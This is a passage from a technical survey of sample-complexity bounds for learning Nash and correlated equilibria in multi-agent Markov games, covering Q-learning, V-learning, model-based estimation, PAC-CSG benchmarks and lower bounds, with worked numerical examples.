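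However, robustness can make learning impossible. If the worst-case probabilities lead to states that the players never see in the real environment, every algorithm will, in some games, have regret that grows in proportion to K, so more data does not help.

Bounds proportional to S do exist for easier problems. The table compares two of them with Multi-Nash-VI for S = 72, two players with four actions each, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, leaving out constants and logarithms:

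| Source | Result | Access to data | Formula | Steps or samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Nash equilibrium | Online play | H⁵S²A/ε² | 33 billion |
| *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* | Correlated equilibrium | Online play | H⁶S(max Aᵢ)²/ε² | 4.6 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Nash equilibrium | Simulator | H⁴SA/ε² | 46 million |

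The bound in the second row has a higher power of H and is lower only because S is larger than H here. In the third row, the learner can sample any joint action in any state, so it doesn't need to explore.

In two-player zero-sum games, Li and colleagues need only H⁴SA/ε² steps of online play, the same rate as with the simulator. For general-sum games with more players, they still cite the 2021 bound, which has a factor of S². The saving in S relies on the fixed value function of zero-sum games, so a proof that extends it to those games would need a substitute for that function.

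## Updating estimates one sample at a time

Multi-Nash-VI reaches a Nash equilibrium without conditions on the stage games, but it has to store a model, which takes 829,440 transition counts for the game with 72 states, 16 joint actions and 10 steps. Q-learning needs only a table of values, and each sample changes one entry. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, proved that such updates are enough to find a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In general-sum games, the same argument yields only a correlated equilibrium.

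### Two tables and a joint policy

Let r be the reward that player 1 receives and player 2 pays, and let A = A₁A₂ be the number of joint actions. For every step, state and joint action, optimistic Nash Q-learning keeps an upper estimate U, which starts at H, and a lower estimate L, which starts at 0. Each state also has an upper value u, a lower value l and a joint policy π. At each step of an episode, the algorithm does the following.

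1. It draws a joint action a from π(s) and observes r and the next state s′. Let t be the number of times the players have now tried a in this state at this step.
2. It updates one entry in each table:

   U(s, a) ← (1 − αₜ) U(s, a) + αₜ (r + u(s′) + βₜ),

L(s, a) ← (1 − αₜ) L(s, a) + αₜ (r + l(s′) − βₜ).
3. It computes a new π(s) from the two tables and sets u(s) and l(s) to the averages of U(s, a) and L(s, a) under π(s).

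The learning rate is αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t), and the bonus is βₜ = c√(H³ι/t), where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor.

The policy π(s) in the third step is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the stage game in which player 1's payoff is U and player 2's is −L. Player 1 therefore cannot raise its expected payoff by switching to a fixed action while player 2's action is still drawn from π(s), and the same holds for player 2. These conditions are A₁ + A₂ linear inequalities, which a linear program solves quickly. A Nash equilibrium would also satisfy them, but it can be hard to compute because the stage game is general-sum whenever U and L differ.

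### Why the learning rate favours recent targets

An entry in the upper table is a weighted average of all its past targets. With a learning rate of 1/t, every target would count equally, including the early ones that used next-state values close to H. A rate of (H + 1)/(H + t) reduces the weight of these early targets faster. If H = 10 and the players have tried a joint action 100 times (t = 100), the last ten targets have about two-thirds of the weight, and the first fifty have less than 0.1%.

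The new rate also limits how errors spread from one step to the one before it. A target contributes to the entry at its own visit and, with decreasing weight, at all later visits. Under the new rate, these weights add up to 1 + 1/H, so over H steps errors grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)ᴴ, which is below e. Under the rate 1/t, their sum would grow without limit.

Forgetting old targets adds sampling noise, because the average then relies on recent ones. The squares of the weights can add up to as much as 2H/t, instead of 1/t with equal weights, so the bonus must be of order H√(H/t) rather than H/√t.

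### A policy that matches the averages

The upper and lower values bracket the game's equilibrium value, and the gap between them shrinks. But Bai and colleagues point out that this guarantees only an accurate estimate of the value. The policies the players used in a given episode may still be easy to exploit, because each entry averages next-state values from many earlier episodes, which were computed for the policies in use at the time.

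Their solution is a certified policy, which reproduces this average during play. Player 1 carries it out as follows, and player 2 does the same with its own random draws.

1. Draw an episode k at random from all K episodes.
2. In the current state, draw an action from player 1's part of the policy that π prescribed there at the start of episode k.
3. Observe the joint action a. Among the earlier occasions, before episode k, on which the players tried a in this state at this step, draw one with the same weights that the table used. Replace k with the episode of that occasion, and go to the next step.

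If there was no earlier occasion, any continuation will do, because the upper estimate was still H and the lower estimate 0.

The certified policy depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state and step, which makes its exploitability hard to measure directly. Bai and colleagues prove that learning a best reply to an arbitrary history-dependent policy is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers use because they believe no efficient algorithm solves it. The players can instead rely on the average gap between u(s₁) and l(s₁), which they can compute.

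### From the gap to a number of episodes

The proof first shows, by backward induction from the last step, that u(s) is at least what player 1 could earn from s onwards against player 2's certified policy. The inductive hypothesis is that this bound holds one step later, for every episode.

1. Each target for U(s, a) used an upper value of the next state. By assumption, this value was at least what player 1 could earn there by replying optimally to the certified policy from that episode.
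2. The data collected before each visit already determined these best-reply values, so sampling errors average zero given the past, and the bonuses outweigh them. U(s, a) is therefore at least the weighted average of player 1's best-reply values against the past policies, taken separately.
3. Player 1 doesn't know which past policy player 2 has drawn and must use one reply against the whole mixture. That reply cannot earn more than the separate best replies earn on average.
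4. Since π(s) is a coarse correlated equilibrium, u(s) is at least what any action of player 1 would get under U against player 2's part of π(s). The claim therefore holds at s too.

The same argument with the signs reversed shows that player 1's certified policy earns at least l(s) whatever player 2 does. The average gap at s₁ therefore bounds the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

The gaps add up much as they did for Multi-Nash-VI. Take the sum, over K episodes, of the gaps in the states that the players visit at a given step. It is at most 1 + 1/H times the same sum one step later, plus bonuses of order √(H³SAK) and some smaller terms. Over H steps, the total is of order √(H⁵SAK). Dividing by K gives an average gap of at most ε after about

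H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

For S = 72, A = 16, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 461 million, compared with 3.3 billion for Multi-Nash-VI. It grows with S rather than S² because the algorithm uses each sample only once, with a value function that does not depend on that sample. The bonus therefore does not have to cover every possible value function.

The tables hold only 23,040 estimates, but producing the certified policy also requires a record of past policies. Each episode changes π in up to ten places, so after 461 million episodes the record holds up to 4.6 billion action distributions. Storing it takes far more memory than the method saves during learning.

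### Where the argument stops in general-sum games

The bonus argument doesn't require the players' interests to be opposed. Each player could keep its own upper and lower tables, and its upper value would still bound what it could earn against the others' past policies. The difficulty is combining those past policies into something the players can use.

Suppose two manufacturers each decide whether to enter a market. If either stays out, each earns 0.6. If both enter, they choose between two technical standards, X and Y, with these rewards:

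| Manufacturer 1, manufacturer 2 | Reward to manufacturer 1 | Reward to manufacturer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, X | 1 | 0.5 |
| X, Y | 0 | 0 |
| Y, X | 0 | 0 |
| Y, Y | 0.5 | 1 |

This stage game has a Nash equilibrium where both players choose X and another where both choose Y. Suppose the solver picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Without the bonuses, the two totals are equal, so the solver picks the equilibrium with the larger bonus. That is the one the players have tried less often, so they alternate between X and Y, however small the bonuses become.

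Each manufacturer's estimate for both entering then averages 1 and 0.5, and settles near 0.75. Both enter, because 0.75 is more than 0.6. But in every episode, one of them gets only 0.5 and would have gained 0.1 by staying out, so the exploitability is always 0.1 and more data does not reduce it.

Replaying past episodes doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium either. If a shared coin decides between X and Y, each manufacturer expects 0.75 and neither gains by ignoring the coin or staying out, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But if each manufacturer tosses its own coin, they choose the same standard only half the time and each expects 0.375, so either could gain 0.225 by staying out.

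In a zero-sum game, players can safely randomize over their policies independently. If two policies each guarantee player 1 at least v against any opponent, a random choice between them also guarantees at least v, however player 2 chooses. The lower table measures this kind of guarantee. In a general-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff usually depends on what the others do, so it is not guaranteed.

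The same is true of the joint policies at single states. Bai and colleagues show that in a zero-sum stage game with value N, the players' marginal strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. Player 1's expected payoff in the correlated equilibrium is at least what its best action earns against player 2's marginal strategy, which is at least N. By the same reasoning for player 2, the payoff is at most N. The payoff and both best-response values therefore equal N, so neither player gains by deviating when they choose independently.

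Multi-Nash-VI avoids the averaging by recomputing values backward. In an episode where the solver picks X, the algorithm would value entry at 0.5 for manufacturer 2, who would stay out. Adalat and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't cover this game with the highest-total rule, because small errors can switch the selected payoffs between X and Y.

### Freezing the later steps

Incremental updates can still reach a Nash equilibrium if the equilibria at later steps stop changing before the learner uses their values. A learner that controls all the players could settle the last step first and then work backwards, handling one state at a time:

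1. Treat the players as a single learner that is rewarded only for reaching state s at step h, and use ordinary Q-learning to find a policy that reaches it nearly as often as possible.
2. If even this policy reaches s with a probability below about ε/(SH²), skip the state.
3. Otherwise, return to s until the players have tried each joint action about H⁴/ε² times, and keep a running average of each player's reward plus the frozen value of the next state.
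4. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the resulting stage game, and freeze its policies and payoffs.

Every target for an entry now uses the same next-state values, so no mixture arises. The sampling error at each step is at most of order ε/H, and the skipped states together change any player's value by at most order ε. With suitable constants, the frozen policies are an ε-Nash equilibrium. The method stores no transition counts and needs no conditions on the stage games.

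With the numbers above, this method needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ episodes, roughly 500 million times the figure for Multi-Nash-VI. Bai and colleagues cite a bound of H⁴SA/ξ² episodes for a single Q-learner to come within ξ of the optimum. Here ξ is about ε/(SH²) and there are SH searches, so the searches take about H⁹S⁴A/ε² episodes. Collecting the samples adds about H⁷S²A/ε³. To be competitive, an incremental method would have to learn about all steps at once, while the later equilibria are still changing.

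### V-learning and correlated equilibria

V-learning accepts a correlated equilibrium as its goal and, in exchange, gives up the table of joint actions. In Bai and colleagues' version for opposed players, each player keeps one value for each state and step, and a running loss for each of its own actions there. Suppose player 1 plays an action that it had chosen with probability p, receives r and arrives in s′. It assigns this action a loss of

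(H − r − u(s′))/(p + η),

where η is a small constant, and assigns its other actions a loss of zero. Dividing by p makes up for how seldom the player tries an action. The player then updates a weighted average of each action's losses and chooses actions with probabilities that fall exponentially as this average rises.

This method is for bandit problems, in which a learner sees only the result of the action it chose. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary sets the losses, so the other player may change its policy at any time. The error depends on the player's own number of actions. In two-player zero-sum games, the bound is H⁶S(A₁ + A₂)/ε² episodes, and the output is again a certified policy, which replays policies from earlier episodes.

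For the example game, V-learning's bound is 2.3 billion episodes, five times the bound for optimistic Nash Q-learning. V-learning's bound is smaller only if A₁A₂ is larger than H(A₁ + A₂). With ten steps and equal action sets, this requires more than 20 actions per player.

Later work extended V-learning to general-sum games, where it learns a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players can learn separately, but to use what they have learned, they must replay their past policies with shared random draws.

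*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* adapts V-learning to games in which a player's immediate reward depends on its own action and a total over the other players' actions. In an electricity market, for example, a household's bill depends on its own use and on total demand, which affects the price. A household that sees total demand can work out what each of its possible choices would have cost at that moment. It therefore learns the immediate reward for every action from one observation, but it sees the next state only for the action it took.

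The algorithm uses this information in two ways:

- It averages past immediate losses to predict the next ones, and includes the predictions when it chooses an action.
- It updates a state's value only after a batch of visits. Each batch is longer than the one before, and it grows faster when the total has fluctuated more.

The bound is H⁵S max Aᵢ/ε² episodes for a coarse correlated equilibrium, or 115 million in the example. For the stricter correlated equilibrium, the bound is larger by a factor of max Aᵢ. Good predictions tighten the error bound within a batch, but they don't change the order of the overall bound. In simulations of a power grid with renewable energy, users could gain less by deviating from the learned policies than from those learned by earlier batch-based versions of V-learning.

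### A smaller memory and a gap in the proof

Li and colleagues tried to avoid storing past policies in zero-sum games. Their algorithm, ME-Nash-QL, returns one policy per player that depends only on the state and step, and it uses memory of order SAH.

It also reduces sampling noise by splitting each next-state value into a reference value and the difference from it. The reference stops changing soon after a state's upper and lower values come within 1 of each other. All the samples can then help to estimate the average reference value, while the recent ones need to estimate only the difference, which varies less. The stated bound is

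H⁴SA/ε² + H⁷SA/ε steps.

The first term is smaller by a factor of H² than the older bound for optimistic Nash Q-learning, H⁶SA/ε² steps. But the second term is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/H³, and the newer bound as a whole is better than the older one only if ε is below about 1/H. For the example game, the first term is 46 million steps and the second is 23 billion, while the older bound is 4.6 billion. Even for a single learner, Chen and colleagues describe it as an open question whether model-free methods can match the best bounds in all cases and keep their memory advantage.

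The proof also has a problem. It relies on u(s) being at least what player 1 could earn against player 2's current policy. But the algorithm keeps the old upper value when it is lower than the new one, and the old value came from an earlier policy.

A one-step game where only player 2 has a choice shows the error. Player 2 loses 0.5 by going left and 0.8 by going right. Suppose the estimates of this loss range from 0.4 to 0.6 for left and from just above 0.4 to 1 for right. Player 2 goes left because its lower estimate is smaller. One more visit raises left's lower estimate above right's, so player 2 switches to right. The upper value should now be 1, but the algorithm keeps 0.6 and reports a gap of about 0.2, although player 2 could lose 0.3 less by going back to left.

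Li and colleagues recommend the policies from the episode with the smallest gap. Since the algorithm never increases the gap, the last episode always qualifies, even if player 2 is trying the worse action in it. The proof therefore doesn't support the guarantee for a single policy. The bound on average exploitability relies on the same inequality, so it also needs a new proof.

The error has worse consequences in general-sum games. Li and colleagues extend the algorithm to any number of players, with a bound of order H⁴SA/ε² steps. They remark that a Nash solver can replace the one for coarse correlated equilibria, which would give an efficient incremental method for Nash equilibria without conditions on the stage games. But when the solver alternates between standards X and Y, the algorithm keeps each manufacturer's lowest upper value, about 0.5, and its highest lower value, about 1, so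 the supposed upper bound ends up below the lower bound.

If manufacturer 1 alone decided whether to enter, it would value entry at 0.5 and eventually stay out, which yields 0.6. If the solver's last choice was X, manufacturer 1 could gain 0.4 by entering, but it would not learn this because it would never enter again. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every rule that selects an equilibrium.

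## Estimating the game first and solving it afterwards

The incremental methods in the previous section work poorly in general-sum games because the equilibria keep changing while the players learn. In the main alternative to Nash Q-learning, the players collect data until they can estimate the transition probabilities accurately, and only then compute an equilibrium of the estimated game.

Estimating the game first is usually the better choice when one learner controls the exploration or has a simulator, and when it can store the estimates. A game with 72 states, 16 joint actions and the same transition probabilities at every step requires 82,944 transition counts. Chen and colleagues point out that a learner can also reuse the model for new tasks without collecting more data. The learner's user can also compare several equilibria before choosing one. Nash Q-learning remains attractive when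 the model is too large to store or when rewards earned during learning matter.

### Why an equilibrium of the estimate is good enough

Suppose that, for every player and every choice of policies, the values in the true and estimated games differ by at most ε/2. Write V for true values and V̂ for estimated ones, and let π be a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game. If player i switches to another policy πᵢ′, then

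Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ V̂ᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) + ε/2 ≤ V̂ᵢ(π) + ε/2 ≤ Vᵢ(π) + ε.

The middle inequality holds because π is an equilibrium of the estimated game, and the other two come from comparing the estimated game with the true one. Therefore, no player can gain more than ε by deviating from π in the true game. If the solver is inexact and a player could still gain up to α in the estimated game, the bound becomes ε + α.

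The argument still holds when equilibrium values jump, because it compares the values of fixed policies, which change smoothly with the transition probabilities. In the third section's game where only player 2 has a choice, suppose player 2's true payoff is 0.001 lower for going right than for going left, but the estimated payoff is 0.001 higher. Player 2 goes right in the estimated equilibrium, and could gain only 0.001 in the true game by going left instead.

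But player 1 gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get in the true game's only equilibrium. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021) leaves open whether the computed policies must give the players about as much as some exact equilibrium would. This example shows that they need not. It also works when the players know the rewards, because uncertain transitions can produce the same payoffs.

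### A sample count with a simulator

Take a discounted game with known rewards between 0 and 1. Let d be the largest total error in any estimated distribution, where the total error is the sum of the absolute errors in its probabilities. Fix any policies, and let D be the largest difference between their values in the two games over all states. In each state, the error in the distribution over next states contributes at most γ × (d/2) × 1/(1 − γ), and the difference in the next state's value contributes at most γD. Therefore

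D ≤ γD + γd/(2(1 − γ)), which gives D ≤ γd/(2(1 − γ)²).

The equilibrium argument needs D ≤ ε/2, so d can be at most ε(1 − γ)²/γ. The bound on total error from the seventh section guarantees this for all SA pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples per pair is at least

n = 2γ²(S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴).

The total number of samples is of order S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). For S = 72, A = 16, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, n is about 3.9 million and the total is about 4.5 billion.

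Once the players have solved the estimated game, they can often prove a better guarantee from the same data. The derivation assumed that the values of next states could differ by as much as 1/(1 − γ). If the equilibrium's estimated values differ by at most w across states, the exploitability is at most γdw/(1 − γ). When the two firms from the first section always hold, w is 0.94 instead of 10, so they need less than a hundredth of the samples.

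Subramanian and colleagues tested a bound of this kind on a game with three states and two players. They changed the rewards by up to 0.01 and moved up to 5% of the probability in each transition distribution. According to the bound, the players could gain at most 0.034 and 0.030, and the actual gains were 0.0053 and 0.0028. Their values are (1 − γ) times those used here. The bound would have been 0.83 if it had not used the observed spread of values.

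### A smaller count that does not cover every equilibrium

Subramanian and colleagues also state a sample count without the extra factor of S. In the units used here, it is of order 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples per pair, or SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) in total. They state it for every equilibrium of the estimated game.

The proof fixes the other players' policies and applies a single-learner theorem to the remaining player. That theorem assumes that the environment does not depend on the samples, but the other players' policies are part of the environment, and the solver computes them from the same samples.

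This matters when a player is indifferent. Suppose γ = 0.5 and player 1 can take 0.25 now or gamble on moving to one of a million equally likely states. In each of those states, player 2 decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0, and player 2 gets nothing either way. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the simpler of the paper's two bounds requires about 16,000 samples per pair, so the estimated game contains at most 16,000 of the million states. In one of its equilibria, player 2 gives player 1 a reward of 1 in those states and 0 in all the others. Gambling is then worth 0.5 in the estimated game but at most 0.008 in the true game, so player 1 could gain 0.24 by taking the 0.25.

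The count with the factor of S avoids this problem because it covers every possible value function, and it can be the smaller of the two. For the three-state game, with γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 in the units used here and 99% confidence, it is about 120,000 samples per pair. Subramanian and colleagues calculate 11.1 million from their simpler bound and 833,348 from their sharper one, which uses only a lower limit for an unknown constant. In most of 1,000 trials with 833,348 samples per pair, the exploitability was less than a thousandth of the tolerance.

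The example cannot arise in a zero-sum game, because a choice that doesn't affect one player's payoff doesn't affect the other's either. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games...* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves that estimating a zero-sum game first and solving it afterwards is nearly optimal in its dependence on the number of states, the horizon and ε, but not on the numbers of actions.

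### Games without a last step

In an infinite-horizon game, repeated Nash backups may cycle forever, and the Q-values may not determine the equilibrium. An estimated model avoids both problems because it contains the rewards and transition probabilities, which the players can give to a solver that does not rely on backups. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, used nonlinear programming. By Fink's theorem, every estimated discounted game has a stationary equilibrium for the solver to find.

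The other way out is to ignore everything after the first H steps, with H large enough that later rewards are worth at most ε in total. The players solve this shorter game backwards and follow the resulting policies, which depend on the time step. If V^H counts only the first H steps, any deviation satisfies

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ^H(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) + ε ≤ Vᵢ^H(π) + ε ≤ Vᵢ(π) + ε,

where the last step holds because rewards are never negative. What the players do after step H does not matter.

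For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H is 47. The two firms could hold for 46 periods and cut in the 47th, and neither could gain more than 0.1 by deviating from the start. The guarantee weakens as the end approaches. Rewards after period 47 could be worth more than 4 when discounted to period 40.

### Exploring without rewards

Without a simulator, the players have to reach the states they want to learn about. Multi-VI-Zero, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, explores an episodic game while ignoring the rewards. One learner controls all the players and treats uncertainty as the only thing to collect. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and computes

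W(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) w(s′) + βₜ, but at most H,

where w(s′) is the largest W at the next state and βₜ is a bonus like the one in Multi-Nash-VI. The players then take the joint action with the largest W in each state.

For any policies, w(s) is at least the difference between their true and estimated values from s onwards. The proof is by induction backwards from the last step: the bonus bounds the sampling error at the current step, and the expected w of the next state bounds the later errors. Once w(s₁) is at most ε/2, the equilibrium argument applies to play from the starting state. The bonuses shrink as they did for Multi-Nash-VI, so the number of episodes is again of order H⁴S²A/ε².

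Estimating the game first reduces computation. The learner only has to compute maxima while it explores, so with 72 states and ten steps it solves 720 stage games, once, at the end. Multi-Nash-VI would solve about 5 × 10¹³ stage games if it made one pass per episode. The same data can also be used for other reward functions. But the players may receive very little reward while they explore, so there is no useful bound on regret.

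For two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues reduce the leading term to H⁴SA/ε², times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of reward functions. They also prove that the number of samples needed for reward-free exploration must grow with the product of the two players' action counts.

### PAC-CSG: planning for every plausible game

In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) keep a set of plausible games instead of a single estimate. Their algorithm, PAC-CSG, is for objectives common in software verification, such as the probability of reaching a target state or the total reward collected on the way there. It is also meant to find an equilibrium with a high total payoff.

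After n visits to a pair, the algorithm considers every distribution whose total distance from the observed frequencies is at most

√((2/n) ln((2^S − 2)/δ′)),

where δ′ is that pair's share of the permitted failure probability. With high probability, the true game always belongs to the resulting set. The solver looks for a robust ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε in any game in the set. If it finds one, the policies are an ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game. Among all robust ε-equilibria, it picks the one with the highest total payoff in the worst case.

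The algorithm stops exploring once the set is small enough. If each distribution has a total error of at most d, the distributions over states after h steps differ by at most hd. With rewards of at most R_max per step, summing over H steps shows that the error in any policy's value is at most

Δ = R_max H² d/2.

An exact equilibrium of the true game may leave a player some gain from deviating in another game from the set. A policy's value in each of these games is within Δ of its value in the central estimate, so it differs by at most 2Δ between them. The gain from a deviation is the difference between two values, so it changes by at most 4Δ. When Δ is at most ε/4, every exact equilibrium of the true game is a robust ε-equilibrium, so the solver can consider it. The two players' total payoff also changes by at most 4Δ, so the policies the solver returns earn at most ε less in total than the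 best exact equilibrium.

### Reaching every pair

PAC-CSG treats a pair as known after a fixed number of visits. To find unknown pairs, it sets up a problem in which a single learner controls both players, earns 1 for reaching any unknown pair and then stops. The learner maximises its probability of reaching one in the worst plausible game. R-max instead explores by assuming the best about unknown pairs.

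Each pair needs about R_max²H⁴S/ε² visits, and there are at most SA pairs. If the players can reach every pair with probability at least p_reach per trajectory, the total is of order

R_max²H⁴S²A/(p_reach ε²) trajectories.

Apart from p_reach, this is the same formula as for Multi-Nash-VI when R_max = 1. The factor 1/p_reach comes with a stronger guarantee, since the policies are nearly in equilibrium from every state, not just from the start.

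The definition of p_reach takes the worst case over all games with the same possible transitions, however unlikely those transitions are. If the two firms start in a strong market, the market can weaken in any period, but in some games with the same possible transitions this almost never happens. For a fixed number of periods, p_reach is therefore zero and the theorem does not apply. In their software, He and Parker assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.00001. Over ten periods, this would make p_reach about 0.0001 for the two firms and multiply the bound by more than 10,000.

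The theorem also assumes that there are two players, that one central learner controls both during exploration, and that this learner knows the rewards and which transitions are possible. The theorem treats the equilibrium solver as perfect and does not count the solver's running time.

### When no exact equilibrium exists

Fink's existence proof needs values that vary continuously with the policies. Discounting ensures this, but the probability of eventually reaching a target can jump as the policies change. An example is a simple version of Hide-or-Run, one of He and Parker's benchmarks. Player 1 is hiding and wants to run home, while player 2 has one snowball. If player 1 runs just as player 2 throws, player 1 loses. If player 2 throws while player 1 hides, or waits while player 1 runs, player 1 gets home. If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, they repeat the round.

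If player 1 runs with probability x > 0 in each round, it gets home with probability at least 1 − x. Reducing x toward 0 improves this guarantee, but at x = 0 player 2 can wait forever and player 1 never gets home. Player 1 therefore has no best policy, and the game has no exact equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting home later is worth less, and player 1's best choice is to run with probability 0.24.

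If the solver finds no robust ε-equilibrium when Δ is at most ε/4, PAC-CSG reports that the true game has no exact stationary equilibrium. This conclusion would be sound with a perfect solver, but a perfect solver would almost always find a robust ε-equilibrium. He and Parker note that approximate stationary equilibria exist for every positive tolerance. If 4Δ is below ε, an equilibrium of the true game with tolerance ε − 4Δ is a robust ε-equilibrium, by the same argument as for an exact one. In practice, then, PAC-CSG reports that no exact equilibrium exists because the solver has missed a robust ε-equilibrium, which it might also do when the true game has an exact one.

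For objectives without a time limit, He and Parker replace H with S/p_T, and the bound becomes R_max²S⁶A/(ε²p_T⁴p_reach). Here p_T is the smallest probability of reaching a target within S steps, taken over all policies that eventually reach one. This probability must be positive even for policies that delay, so the theorem does not cover Hide-or-Run, where player 1 can delay arbitrarily long.

### Six benchmarks

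He and Parker tested PAC-CSG on six small games, with ten runs per test. The table shows one test for each game, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Objective | Trajectories (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic Preferences | No exact stationary equilibrium | Reward until target | About 80 | None found in all 10 runs |
| Delayed Coordination | Three coordinated choices in a row | Reward over 5 steps | 184 | Best total, 3.24 |
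| Hide-or-Run | No best policy | Reach target eventually | 13 | Approximate equilibrium, hiding with probability 0.999 |
| Mixed NE | Players must randomise | Reach targets eventually | 43 | Best total, 1 |
| Safe vs. Risky | Actions differ in sensitivity to errors | Reach targets eventually | 59 | Best total, 1 |
| Traffic Merge | Coordination over several steps | Reach target within 5 steps | 31 | Best value, 1 |

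In the four games with an exact equilibrium, the learned policies earned as much as those the solver finds when given the true probabilities.

Directed exploration made the most difference in Delayed Coordination, where PAC-CSG needed 43 million trajectories and random play needed 730 million, with ε = 0.2 and no time limit. An optimistic version, which plans for the best plausible game, needed almost the same number of trajectories as PAC-CSG in all four games where He and Parker compared them. The tests therefore support directed exploration but give little reason to prefer PAC-CSG's worst-case planning.

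They also provide little evidence about the factor 1/p_reach. The algorithm works in rounds and uses p_reach to set the number of trajectories per round. In four of the six games, the reported totals come to 28 to 33 trajectories per round, which is what the formula gives when p_reach is 1.

In variants of Safe vs. Risky, the number of trajectories grew with the number of states to the power 1.44 (2 in the theorem), the number of joint actions to the power 0.89 (1 in the theorem), the horizon to the power 3.94 (4 in the theorem) and 1/ε to the power 2.11 (2 in the theorem). The exponents for the horizon and ε match closely mostly because the algorithm uses a formula containing H² and ε to decide when it has enough visits to stop. It would use the same rule even in a game whose equilibrium was obvious after a hundred trajectories.

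Stopping early can still leave the players with a much lower payoff. In one run of Delayed Coordination, He and Parker recomputed the policies every 200 rounds. The total payoff was 0 for about the first third of training, then 1, and reached the maximum of 2 only in the last few rounds. Until then, a single hard-to-reach pair had kept the set of plausible games large.

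## Lower bounds, many players and the cost of computing Nash equilibria

The earlier sections give upper bounds for particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might need fewer samples. A lower bound applies to every algorithm. To prove one, researchers construct games that require different policies but look so similar during play that no algorithm can tell them apart with fewer samples than the bound.

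### The least a single learner needs

The standard lower bound comes from a problem with only one learner. Chen and colleagues build it from pairs of states, one good and one bad. The learner receives a reward of 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state, which it can never leave. Every action in the good state has a probability of about 1/H of leading to the bad state. In outline, one action at each step is slightly safer, with a probability of 1/H − g/H² for some small g. The learner doesn't know which action is safer, and the safer action may differ from step to step.

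With H = 10 and g = 1, the risk is 10% for an ordinary action and 9% for the safer one. A learner that always takes ordinary actions earns 6.51 per episode on average, while one that always takes the safer action earns 6.78. The learner has to try each action many times to notice the difference, because the outcome of one try has a standard deviation of about 0.3. The standard error falls to one percentage point, the difference between the two risks, only after about 900 tries.

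The general formula follows in four steps.

1. Wrong choices throughout an episode cost an amount of order g. Each one adds g/H² to the risk of losing up to H remaining rewards, and there are H steps.
2. The outcome of a try has a variance of about 1/H. Telling apart two risks that differ by g/H² therefore takes about (1/H)/(g/H²)² = H³/g² tries of each action.
3. To come within ε of the optimum, the learner must find the safer actions when g is of order ε. With A actions, this takes about H³A/ε² episodes. One episode allows a try at every step, so the learner can study all H steps in parallel.
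4. If there are S/2 separate pairs of states and each episode starts in a random one, experience with one pair doesn't help with the others.

The lower bound is therefore of order H³SA/ε² episodes.

This formula describes growth and is not a count for any particular game. With S = 72, four actions, and H = 10 and g = 1 as before, the learner needs roughly 130,000 episodes to try each action 900 times in each of 36 pairs. The constants in Chen and colleagues' proof are so loose that it guarantees only that the average loss is at least 0.005 over the first 160 episodes.

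### From one learner to several players

Single-agent reinforcement learning is a special case of a game in which only one player's actions affect rewards and transitions. In an ε-Nash equilibrium or an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game, that player's value is within ε of optimal, so finding either equilibrium solves the single-agent problem. The single-agent lower bound therefore applies to games, and it is largest when that player is the one with the most actions, which gives a lower bound of H³·S·max Aᵢ/ε² episodes.

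The published lower bounds are written differently but agree up to a constant factor. For two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues quote H³S(A₁ + A₂)/ε² episodes, where A₁ + A₂ is at most twice the larger of the two. For learning with a simulator, Chen and colleagues state H⁴·S·max Aᵢ/ε² samples. The simulator bound has an extra factor of H because it counts single steps rather than episodes of H steps.

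The table compares lower and upper bounds for S = 72, two players with four actions each, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, leaving out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms:

| Goal and access to data | Lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, zero-sum, online play | 1.2 million episodes | 4.6 million | 4 |
| Nash, general-sum, online play | 1.2 million episodes | 3.3 billion | 2,880 |
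| Nash, general-sum, simulator | 11.5 million samples | 46 million | 4 |
| Coarse correlated, general-sum, simulator | 11.5 million samples | 23 million | 2 |

The ratio of 2,880 is the product of H, S and the other player's four actions. With a simulator, only the four actions remain.

The last upper bound is for Q-FTRL, an algorithm that chooses its simulator queries adaptively and separately for each player. Chen and colleagues give a bound of H⁴S(A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε² samples, which depends on the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product. Q-FTRL also finds Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, where its bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

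In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still described it as an open question whether the sum of the players' action counts can be reduced to the maximum. With ten players and two actions each, the factor would be 2 instead of 20. They conjecture that the lower bound is tight for learning equilibria in Markov games. This may be true for coarse correlated equilibria, but it can hold for Nash equilibria only if the number of players is fixed.

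### Exponential growth with the number of players

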